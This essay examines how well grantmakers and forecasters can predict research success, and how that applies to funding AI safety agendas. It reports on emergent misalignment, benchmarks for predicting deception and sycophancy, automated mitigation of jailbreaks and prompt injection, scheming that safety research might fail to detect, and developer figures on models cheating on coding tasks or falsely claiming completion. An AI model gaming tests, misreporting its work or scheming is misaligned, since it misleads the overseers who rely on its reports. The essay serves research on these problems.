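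Staff usually spent only seconds or minutes on a forecast, even though they had studied the grant for much longer. Prieto's colleague Luke Muehlhauser suggests this explains the good calibration and low resolution, since people can learn to avoid overconfidence with fairly little effort, but they need to do research to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Staff could see charts of their own calibration, but their accuracy didn't seem to improve over time, according to Prieto's slides. For comparison, untrained participants in the first year of the Good Judgment Project scored 0.21, though they answered different questions and could update their answers.

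GiveWell, which recommends grants mainly in global health, found a similar pattern with more overconfidence. *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) examines 660 forecasts that GiveWell's researchers made between 2021 and 2023, of which 198 had known outcomes. Among those 198, events they thought unlikely happened somewhat more often than predicted, and events they thought likely happened somewhat less often. For example, forecasts in the 10–20% range averaged 17%, but 25% of those events happened. GiveWell also found that it and its grantees were often too optimistic about timelines. For instance, GiveWell had given a 60% chance that a water-treatment programme would meet a cost-effectiveness target by April 2023, but by then it didn't have enough new data to update its estimate.

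### What happened to early Long-Term Future Fund grants

The Long-Term Future Fund makes smaller and often more speculative grants, including grants to individuals who work on AI safety. In 2021, Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* evaluated the grants the fund made in November 2018 and April 2019. He searched Google and two online forums for each grantee, then judged how the project had turned out. He left out five grants because of possible conflicts of interest. The other 23 averaged about $35,000.

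| Outcome | Grants | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, met or exceeded expectations, and they received 41% of the money. Sempere, however, describes the success rate as 30 to 40%. If all six grants with little information succeeded, the rate would be 74%. When Sempere followed up on some grantees, he found that some had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

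The table isn't a test of forecasts in the way Prieto's data are, because the fund's grantmakers hadn't given probabilities. Sempere had to work out what to expect from each project when he already knew how it had turned out. Six projects did better than expected and six did worse, which is mildly reassuring, but a different evaluator might have set the expectations higher or lower.

Sempere's standards of success also varied from project to project. Robert Miles received $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment, and his average views rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere rated this better than expected, but noted that nobody knew whether the videos had led anyone to become a researcher or donor. He counted a community centre in Moscow as a success mainly because, by its organiser's account, it had survived and become financially independent. A funder can't judge from either outcome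 how well the grantmakers could pick research.

Sempere found that grantees seemed to have done much better when they had already done the kind of work they applied to do. A funder can check for such experience before awarding a grant, and the finding fits the evidence that past records are of some use in predicting success. But Sempere knew the grantees' histories when he judged their success, and only 17 grants could be classified, so the pattern is little more than a reasonable hypothesis.

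### A result that researchers didn't expect

A surprising experiment by Owain Evans and his colleagues provides some evidence on researchers' foresight. They gave the language model GPT-4o extra training, known as fine-tuning, on computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then misbehaved in ways unrelated to code, including giving malicious advice and praising Nazis. This didn't happen when the training code was secure. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

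Before sharing the result, the team asked people to predict it. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans recalls that respondents to this "little survey" did not expect it. He also says he knows of no theoretical argument that had predicted it.

Evans describes the survey without giving numbers. Even if every respondent had got it wrong, one surprising result would be weak evidence about researchers' foresight. Suppose researchers give each of 100 possible findings a 5% chance, and five turn out to be true. Their forecasts were perfectly calibrated, but people will remember the five true findings, which will all look like failures of foresight. A fair test would compare the same researchers' forecasts with the results of many experiments, including those that found nothing unusual.

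A funder can also back the people who make a finding without predicting the finding itself. In an account of *finding emergent misalignment*, one of the researchers says that the discovery took several steps that could easily not have happened, and that the team was very lucky. If so, nobody could have proposed the experiment to a funder a year earlier.

### Predicting misbehaviour from training data

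After researchers found that narrow training could cause broad misbehaviour, *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduced AlignmentForecastBench to test whether forecasters could predict it from the training data. Each question names a model, a dataset and a type of failure, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The forecaster gives the probability that fine-tuning the model on the dataset will make that failure significantly more common.

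To find the answers, Chen and colleagues trained 17 models on 32 datasets. They measured each of 16 failures with 200 multiple-choice questions, each with one misaligned answer. For the final test they used the five most capable models, along with datasets that their forecasting system hadn't seen.

Leading language models did badly when Chen and colleagues simply asked them for a probability, with AUCs from 0.48 to 0.65. Models asked to predict their own behaviour did slightly worse than chance, at 0.45.

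In the best system, a language model sampled the dataset, wrote a report on any harmful patterns and rated how strongly the data encouraged each failure. A simple statistical model then combined four numbers: the rating for the failure in question, the highest rating for any failure, how often the failure had appeared in earlier training runs, and how often the target model already showed it.

| Forecaster | AUC | Brier score |
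|---|---|---|
| Statistical model combining the four numbers | 0.80 | 0.134 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four numbers | 0.79 | 0.206 |
| Open model trained on past outcomes | 0.68 | 0.165 |
| The same open model without that training | 0.55 | 0.190 |
| Predicting the overall rate every time | 0.50 | about 0.17 |

Only about 22% of the test cases showed the failure, so always forecasting 22% would score $0.22 \times 0.78 \approx 0.17$, which is harder to beat than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. The best system clearly beat the 0.17 baseline, and the trained open model barely improved on it. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well as the best system, but its probabilities were so badly calibrated that it scored worse than a constant forecast of 22%.

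The test set has 426 cases, but many share a dataset and a model. Each pairing can supply up to 16 failures, so the cases could come from as few as 27 pairings. The system also relied mainly on the highest rating, which measures how harmful the dataset is overall, so a few misjudged datasets could have changed the result considerably. The AUC stayed near 0.80 when Chen and colleagues randomly chose different models and datasets for the test, which partly eases this concern.

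It is unclear whether the forecasts hold for more realistic behaviour. Chen and colleagues used their system to remove suspicious examples from a real training dataset. Models trained on the filtered data generally showed less added misalignment on the multiple-choice questions, but in open-ended conversations with GPT-4.1, the benefit was too small to distinguish from chance.

The designers also had hindsight. They included the highest rating because earlier research had shown that narrow flaws can spread. The benchmark therefore shows that some effects of training became predictable after researchers had discovered the general phenomenon and collected thousands of outcomes, neither of which was available to the people in Evans's survey.

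### Human ideas for automated researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether experienced researchers could improve an automated search by guiding its direction. (Chen also led the benchmark study, and Wen led the study of competing AI methods described above.) AI agents invented training methods, tried them on small language models and used the results to choose what to try next. They worked on ten failures, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy. A method's score was the share of the possible improvement it achieved on several safety benchmarks, and methods that significantly harmed the model's general abilities were disqualified.

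For comparison, 28 researchers proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. They averaged two and a half years in AI safety, had all written a paper on at least one of the ten failures, and could spend up to eight hours on each idea. Their ideas often didn't work. For three of the seven failures, none of their ideas both scored above zero and kept the model's general abilities intact. The scoring was strict, though, since a method got zero if any one of the benchmarks didn't improve.

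The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of about six hours of searching. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure was also the highest of roughly 150 scored attempts, so it partly reflects luck.

A fairer test of the researchers' ability to choose research directions used each of their 30 ideas as the starting point for a new run of agents. The agents had to try the idea faithfully and then build on it, but could abandon it if something else clearly worked better. These runs ended with about the same scores as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

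The agents in the other runs had read a survey of the literature and picked the ideas that looked most promising. The experiment therefore compared the researchers' judgement with that of Claude Opus 4.8, the model behind the agents, and the two may have been equally good. The result doesn't show that the researchers' choices were no better than random.

The starting point may also matter little when agents can change direction so quickly. In a further test on jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues compared teams of five agents. In some teams each agent started with a different human idea, in others all five shared one idea, and the rest started with none. The teams with five ideas tried a wider range of methods at first, but this difference disappeared within about 20 attempts, and they finished no better than the others. Each attempt took about 30 minutes of training. A funder who backs a five-year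 project can't try 20 directions and keep the best, so a poor initial choice matters much more.

Quick tests also have limits as predictors. Chen and colleagues took methods from different points in the benchmark rankings for two kinds of failure and tested the resulting models in open-ended conversations, where lower scores mean safer behaviour. On deception, a method near the bottom of the ranking scored 8.1, one near the middle 5.4 and the top-ranked method 5.7. On prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading, the scores were 7.8, 2.5 and 2.1. Much like the reviewers at NeurIPS, the benchmarks identified the weak candidates but were little help in choosing among the better ones. However, four methods for each failure are too few to be sure.

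A single benchmark was a much worse guide. When one team optimised for only one test of prompt injection, its winning method achieved 71% of the possible improvement on that test, but 2% and −12% on two other tests of the same failure.

### Expert rankings of research areas

Funders also have to choose between whole areas of research. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked experts to rate 105 areas of AI reliability and security research by scoring two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The first was that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The second was that an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score out of 25.

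| Area | Importance (ratings) | Tractability (ratings) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new capabilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.3 |
| Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.2 |
| Tests for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.2 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.7 |
| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.1 |

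The exact ranking deserves little weight because each area received only about five assessments. O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers, and the 53 who took part rated only areas they knew. The area ranked fifteenth, methods for controlling untrusted models, has a promise score of 17.0. If individual ratings vary with a standard deviation of one point, the gap between first and fifteenth place is about as large as its standard error.

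Respondents agreed most about testing, monitoring and detection. Four of the five areas with the least disagreement were among the 15 rated most promising, partly because an average near 5 on a five-point scale leaves little room for disagreement. Respondents disagreed most about putting safety mechanisms into practice, including hardware and infrastructure security.

The respondents may also have favoured their own fields. O'Brien and colleagues recruited mainly by inviting people who had written important papers in each area, then asked them to rate the areas they knew best. The survey was anonymous, so O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check whether respondents gave higher scores to their own work. Evaluators at the medical school described earlier gave lower scores to proposals close to their expertise, but they were judging other people's ideas, not the importance of their own field.

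The broad pattern may be more reliable than the ranking. Several areas of security scored high for importance but low for tractability, such as controlling who can access a model (4.75 and 2.75). *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, a separate ranking by the AI security company Irregular, also found that many of the most important priorities were among the hardest to carry out. Confidential computing, which protects data while a computer is processing it, is among the important but difficult areas in both rankings.

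The rankings would be more useful if someone checked them against results. The tractability ratings would be the easiest to check, because they are tied to a sum of money and a deadline. A funder could give similar amounts to several areas with high ratings and several with low ones, then ask independent judges after two years how much progress each area had made.

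## How far the findings carry over to speculative AI safety agendas

None of the studies of grant scores, replications or competing AI methods measured whether research made AI systems safer in the long run. An AI safety funder can still learn from them, and can learn more when its question closely resembles ones that forecasters have answered well.

### Where predictions have worked

The more successful predictions had some or all of these features: a clear outcome, a short wait to learn it, many similar past cases, and feedback on earlier predictions. Replication forecasts had the first two, whereas a forecast of which papers will become classics can take decades to check.

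Trained models benefited most from past cases and feedback. Wen and colleagues' model and the entries in the COS replication contest both did much better after training on earlier outcomes. The past cases also need to resemble the new ones, because models trained in one field often did much worse in another.

No study varied these features one at a time, so it's unclear how much each matters. They also don't guarantee good forecasts. The traders who bet on new social-science experiments had clear outcomes and a short wait, but they still expected about twice as many hypotheses to succeed as actually did.

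### Three kinds of safety research

Suppose a team proposes a new way to train a chatbot to ignore malicious instructions hidden in web pages. Benchmarks for this already exist, a test on a small model can take less than a day, and researchers have tried many similar methods. A forecaster with enough practice could probably predict the benchmark results with some accuracy.

Interpretability research, which tries to work out what a neural network is computing from its internal activity, is harder to forecast. Researchers can test an interpretability tool by training a model to have a hidden goal and checking whether the tool finds it. This gives a clear answer only for goals that researchers planted. If a goal arises by accident during ordinary training, nobody has a known correct answer to check the tool's output against, and the tool may not work as well.

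Some theoretical work concerns AI systems that don't exist yet. One proposal, debate, would have two AI systems argue over a question while a person judges, in the hope that the person could supervise systems more capable than any human. Forecasters could predict whether somebody will prove a particular theorem about debate, and mathematicians could check the proof. Predicting whether the theorem's assumptions will hold in practice is much harder. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, object that current proposals of this kind assume a person can correctly judge each small step of an argument, although experts may disagree about some of them.

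| | Training method with a benchmark | Interpretability tool | Theory about future systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear outcome | Benchmark score | Only for planted goals | Only for proofs |
| Short wait | Yes | Yes, for planted goals | No |
| Similar past cases | Many | Some | Very few |
| Feedback on forecasts | Easy to arrange | Possible for partial tests | Possible for intermediate steps |

The evidence from other fields therefore applies best to the first column. Even there, it applies only to the benchmark score, and a good score may not mean that a powerful system is safe.

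### When the real test is too dangerous

Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, write about using AI agents to automate alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend. But much of their argument also applies to human researchers. The most direct test of whether a powerful system is safe would be to give it the chance to cause serious harm. That would be reckless, so researchers rely on what Bowkis and colleagues call alignment proxies, such as honesty tests, experiments on deliberately misaligned models, and measurements of a model's internal activity.

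Somebody then has to decide what the results imply about the system they are worried about. Bowkis and colleagues call this a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task", meaning one that has no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They put choosing between research directions, a large part of a funder's job, in the same category.

Scientists in every field make mistakes of this kind, but they can usually correct them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether. Later experiments and theory forced physicists to abandon the idea, and the mistake did no lasting damage. But if researchers wrongly conclude that a powerful AI system is safe, they may discover the error only after the developer has released the system.

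More studies won't necessarily solve the problem, because they may all make the same mistake. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each offer evidence that an AI system isn't scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own), but all assume the same theory of how AI agents behave.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the chance of scheming was 20% beforehand, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the system is safe as if it is scheming. Ten independent papers would reduce the chance to about 1 in 4,000. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the papers' shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming system would produce the same reassuring results as a safe one. The chance of scheming is then about 1 in 40, and more papers based on the same theory would hardly lower it.

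This is an argument rather than a measurement. Safety researchers do get some useful feedback, because some failures of current models are easy to see. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks by default, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks in 29% of samples. Researchers can try to fix these problems and check whether they return in the next model.

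Success in such tests on today's models is good evidence if future systems fail in the same ways as weaker ones, only more severely, but much weaker evidence if the worst failures appear only in systems that can hide them. Safety researchers disagree about which is more likely, and they can't settle the question by studying current models.

### Predicting a result and predicting an agenda

A research agenda is a set of linked projects that share assumptions about what will work. Someone could correctly predict the result of every project for years and still be wrong about whether the agenda will reduce risk.

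The probability that a technical method reduces risk is roughly the product of three probabilities: that it works in tests, that it then also works on the systems that matter, and that developers then use it. The two agendas below are invented to illustrate this.

| | Works in tests | Also works on future systems | Developers use it | Reduces risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda A | 80% | 10% | 50% | 4% |
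| Agenda B | 40% | 50% | 50% | 10% |

Agenda B is the better choice, although A is twice as likely to succeed in tests. Forecasters would get quick feedback only on the first column. Feedback on the second might take many years and could arrive too late to be useful.

The same problem weakens correlations. Suppose reviewers' scores have a correlation of 0.5 with benchmark results, and the benchmark has a correlation of 0.2 with actual safety. If the scores are related to safety only through the benchmark, their correlation with safety is $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$. That is close to the correlation between NIH scores and citations, even though the reviewers would look very good when checked against the benchmark.

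A project can also be useful without achieving its aim. A negative result might persuade other researchers to abandon an agenda that would have wasted years of work. Austria's 1000 Ideas programme funds unconventional basic research. In a survey of its grantees, nearly two thirds said their projects had produced valuable insights even when their initial hypotheses weren't supported (Vingre, Machado and colleagues, 2026, *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program*). Grantees have an obvious reason to describe their projects as valuable, but predicting only whether a hypothesis is right will miss any such benefit.

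### What a weak predictor is worth

Suppose a funder can support a tenth of the proposals it receives, and its reviewers' scores are only weakly related to the projects' value. How much of the total value will it capture by funding the top-scoring tenth?

The answer depends on how unequal the projects are in value. Suppose a project's value is $V = e^{\sigma Z}$, where $Z$ follows a standard bell curve and $\sigma = 1.5$. Values are then lognormal, with a mean about three times the median. Suppose the scores also follow a bell curve and have a correlation of $\rho$ with $Z$, which is the logarithm of value in standard units. The top tenth of proposals then score more than 1.28 standard deviations above the mean.

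To find their share of the value, count each project in proportion to what it is worth. This multiplies the bell curve for $Z$ by $e^{\sigma z}$, and

$$e^{\sigma z}\, e^{-z^2/2} = e^{\sigma^2/2}\, e^{-(z-\sigma)^2/2}.$$

The right-hand side is the same bell curve moved up by $\sigma$, times a constant that cancels when we calculate shares. Moving $Z$ up by $\sigma$ moves the average score up by $\rho\sigma$. The funded tenth's share of the value is therefore the probability that a score from a bell curve centred on $\rho\sigma$ is above 1.28:

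$$\text{share} = \Phi(\rho\sigma - 1.28)$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. The last column of the table gives the chance that a project in the top 1% by value would get funded.

| Correlation of score with log value | Share of all value in the funded tenth | Chance of funding a top-1% project |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random choice) | 10% | 10% |
| 0.09 | 13% | 15% |
| 0.2 | 16% | 22% |
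| 0.4 | 25% | 41% |
| 1 (perfect foresight) | 59% | 100% |

Choosing projects by even the weakest of these predictors, which has a correlation of 0.09, yields about 26% more value than picking the same number at random. Choosing by score would therefore pay for itself even if reviewing cost a quarter as much as the grants.

The table also shows that most of the value is in projects the funder turns down, 87% of it with a correlation of 0.09 and 75% with 0.4. Reviewers aren't responsible for all of this, since even perfect foresight would leave 41% of the value unfunded, but a rejected proposal could easily be one of the best.

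All the inputs are assumptions. The correlation of 0.09 comes from Fang and colleagues, who compared NIH percentiles with raw citations, not their logarithms. Under the assumptions here, a correlation of 0.09 with raw value would mean about 0.17 with its logarithm, close to the 0.2 row. The correlations of 0.2 and 0.4 and the $\sigma$ of 1.5 are illustrative. With a correlation of 0.2, the funded tenth would hold 14% of the value if $\sigma$ were 1 and 19% if it were 2.

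Nobody knows any of these numbers for AI safety. The formula also assumes that no project does harm, whereas some safety research might help developers build dangerous systems sooner. Reviewers who could recognise such projects would be more valuable than the table suggests.

### Trusting the experts

A funder could let experts pick the projects they think best. The figures above are a good argument for this, since a slight advantage over chance adds up across a large budget. Experts can also rule out work that can't succeed. Even Fang and Casadevall, who think reviewers can't rank strong proposals, believe reviewers can generally weed out proposals that are infeasible, badly conceived or unlikely to advance science (*Research Funding*, 2016).

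Expert selection could be worse than chance if the experts share a mistaken view of where the danger lies. If their scores had a correlation of −0.1 with the proposals' actual value, the funded tenth would hold only 8% of the total value, compared with 10% under random selection. A funder would soon notice the mistake with a benchmarked training method, but might never discover it with a theory about future systems.

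### Lotteries among sound proposals

Fang and Casadevall propose a two-stage system. Reviewers decide which proposals are good enough, and a computer then picks the winners at random. If the money covers 10% of applications, the draw might include the best 20% to 30%. Good proposals that miss out could enter the next draw four months later. Fang and Casadevall argue that this would reduce bias and cost less, because reviewers would no longer have to argue over rankings.

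They say the existing system is already "in essence a lottery", in which case replacing it with an open lottery would lose nothing. The worked example suggests that it would lose a little, and that how much depends on how well the scores predict impact.

| Correlation of score with log value | Fund the top tenth | Draw from the top fifth | Draw from the top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 13% | 12% | 12% |
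| 0.2 | 16% | 15% | 14% |
| 0.4 | 25% | 20% | 18% |

When scores predict impact poorly, choosing by lottery loses little, and the time saved for reviewers and applicants could easily outweigh that loss. Gross and Bergstrom used contest theory, the economics of competing for prizes, to argue that partial lotteries could free scientists from constantly applying for grants (described in University of Washington, 2019).

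Applicants' own reports give less reason to expect lotteries to save time. Vingre and colleagues cite a survey of applicants to New Zealand's Explorer Grants, which use a lottery. Of those who responded, 75% said the lottery hadn't changed how long they spent on the application, and 69% said it hadn't changed their approach. A lottery may also attract more applicants. The British Academy, which funds humanities and social science in the UK, introduced one for its small grants in 2022. Applications rose by about 70%, according to its *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). Even if each application took less time, the total time spent applying could have gone up.

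During the trial, researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage received 17% of awards, up from 11%. Their share of applications also rose by six percentage points, so much of the change could have come from who applied. Around 60% of applications passed the quality check and entered the draw, a far larger pool than Fang and Casadevall had in mind. The British Academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because it doesn't yet know the long-term research outcomes.

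The Austrian programme combines a lottery with anonymous applications. Vingre and colleagues found that past citations mattered less for funding under the lottery, while signs of novelty in an applicant's earlier work mattered more. A fair draw can weaken the link with citations, but it can't favour applicants with more novel work, so the novelty result must come from something else, such as which proposals reached the draw, or from chance.

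In the evaluation's surveys, 81% of grant winners and 57% of unfunded applicants thought the lottery was acceptable for this programme, but around half of each group associated it with a higher risk of funding poor projects.

AI-assisted writing could make the first stage harder. Bulla and Mikula (2026) report in *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery* that the share of proposals scoring below an EU fellowship programme's quality threshold fell from about 20% to about 5% as language models spread. They argue that polished writing is now weak evidence of good science, and see this as a reason to use lotteries. But a lottery needs a threshold that keeps out bad proposals, and this one now excludes only about 5% of all proposals.

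For AI safety, the main attraction of a lottery is that it would give an unfashionable agenda a chance. But the agenda would first have to pass a quality check, probably run by the same experts. If they think its assumptions are absurd, it won't reach the draw.

A lottery also makes it easier to study the effects of funding. In *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, Barnett, Blakely and colleagues used New Zealand's funding lotteries to compare researchers who won with similar ones who lost. They followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. That is a small sample given how much research outcomes vary, but a safety funder that ran similar lotteries for many years could learn a good deal about whether its grants make a difference.

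### Funding a broad portfolio

Fang and Casadevall also compare research funding with investment. Few professional fund managers beat the stock market for long, so many investors do better by buying a little of everything. In one study they cite, only 2 of 2,862 funds stayed in the top quarter for five straight years, and about three would be expected to do so by luck alone. They suggest that spreading research money as widely as possible might also give major discoveries the best chance.

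The comparison has a serious weakness. Share prices already reflect what other investors know, so someone who buys at random usually pays less for a bad company than for a good one. But a hopeless proposal can cost a funder as much as a brilliant one, so it is still worth trying to tell them apart.

A better argument for breadth in AI safety is that agendas may fail for different reasons. If a funder backs ten agendas that each have an independent 10% chance of working, the probability that at least one works is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. If it instead backs ten projects that all depend on the same assumption, which has a 10% chance of being true, that probability is at most 10%. The expected number of successes could be the same in both cases, but the first portfolio is much better if one good solution would be enough.

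A portfolio of many projects may therefore be less varied than it looks. A funder would need to check which assumptions its projects share, not just count topics or institutions. Spreading money widely can also leave grants too small to properly test ideas that need a large team or expensive computing. For those ideas, one grant that is large enough is worth more than ten that are too small.

### Small grants first

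A funder could pay for short pilots and then support the most promising ones, instead of predicting which projects will work. The Austrian programme works somewhat like this. It gives €50,000 to €175,000 for up to two years, according to Vingre's *Funding high-risk research*, and successful researchers can apply elsewhere for more. About a fifth of grant holders told the evaluators that their original approach hadn't worked, which is much cheaper to learn from a small grant than from a large one.

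The programme has spent €16.32 million, and its projects have reported €47.5 million in further funding. Vingre and colleagues describe this as at least three euros of additional funding for every euro invested, though the ratio is about 2.9. The total doesn't show how much the same researchers would have raised without the programme. Further grants show that other reviewers liked the projects, which is weak evidence that the research was valuable.

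In the worked example, pilots could be worth the money. Suppose each pilot cost a thirtieth of a full grant, and running one for every proposal used up a third of the budget but raised the correlation from 0.2 to 0.4. The funder could then afford full grants for only the top 6.7% of proposals, but these would hold about 18% of the value, compared with 16% for the top tenth without pilots.

That calculation assumes that the pilots reveal something about the projects' real value. If they predict only benchmark scores, and the correlation with real value stays at 0.2, the funded projects' share falls to 11%. Staged funding therefore suits benchmarked training methods better than theories about future systems. A funder that demands early results from everyone may support only research that is easy to test. This would probably hurt novel work most, since it often takes longer to gain recognition.

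It is also hard to decide in advance what counts as success. The economists Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser note that research grants usually pay upfront and don't commit scientists to specific goals, because the outcome of open-ended research often can't be described beforehand. A strict milestone could also stop researchers from following up an unexpected result like emergent misalignment. A funder might do better to ask at the end of a pilot what the researchers have learned and what they would try next.

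### Recording forecasts along the way

Whichever approach it uses, a safety funder could write down predictions about its grants and score them later. Recording a forecast takes a few minutes, and over time the funder would collect the past cases and feedback that forecasters in this field lack. However, many of Open Philanthropy's forecasts were about milestones such as hiring, which reveal little about the research.

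More useful questions would be about whether a result will hold up beyond the test that produced it. For example, if a training method reduces deception on one benchmark, will it also do so in open-ended conversations? If an interpretability tool finds planted goals in this year's models, will it find them in next year's without adjustment? A funder could learn the answers within months or a couple of years, and they are directly relevant to the second column of the table of agendas.

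Bowkis and colleagues suggest related tests for AI research agents. One is to give an agent a research problem that somebody solved after the agent's training data ended, so the answer is known but the agent can't have seen it. Another is to have agents predict groups of related events, to check whether they allow for the possibility of all their predictions failing together. A funder could test its human advisers similarly, using unpublished results and sets of projects that depend on the same assumption.

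The forecasts would still be only as useful as the tests they predict. Bowkis and colleagues point out that an AI trained to predict the results of honesty tests learns nothing about honesty if the tests don't measure it, and the same is true of people who forecast test results. Recording forecasts could also tempt staff to choose projects with predictable results, or to write questions they expect to get right. To address the first problem, a funder could judge staff on the accuracy of their probabilities, not on how many of their projects succeed, so that recommending a project with a 10% chance of working doesn't count against them. It can reduce the second by having someone else write and score the questions.
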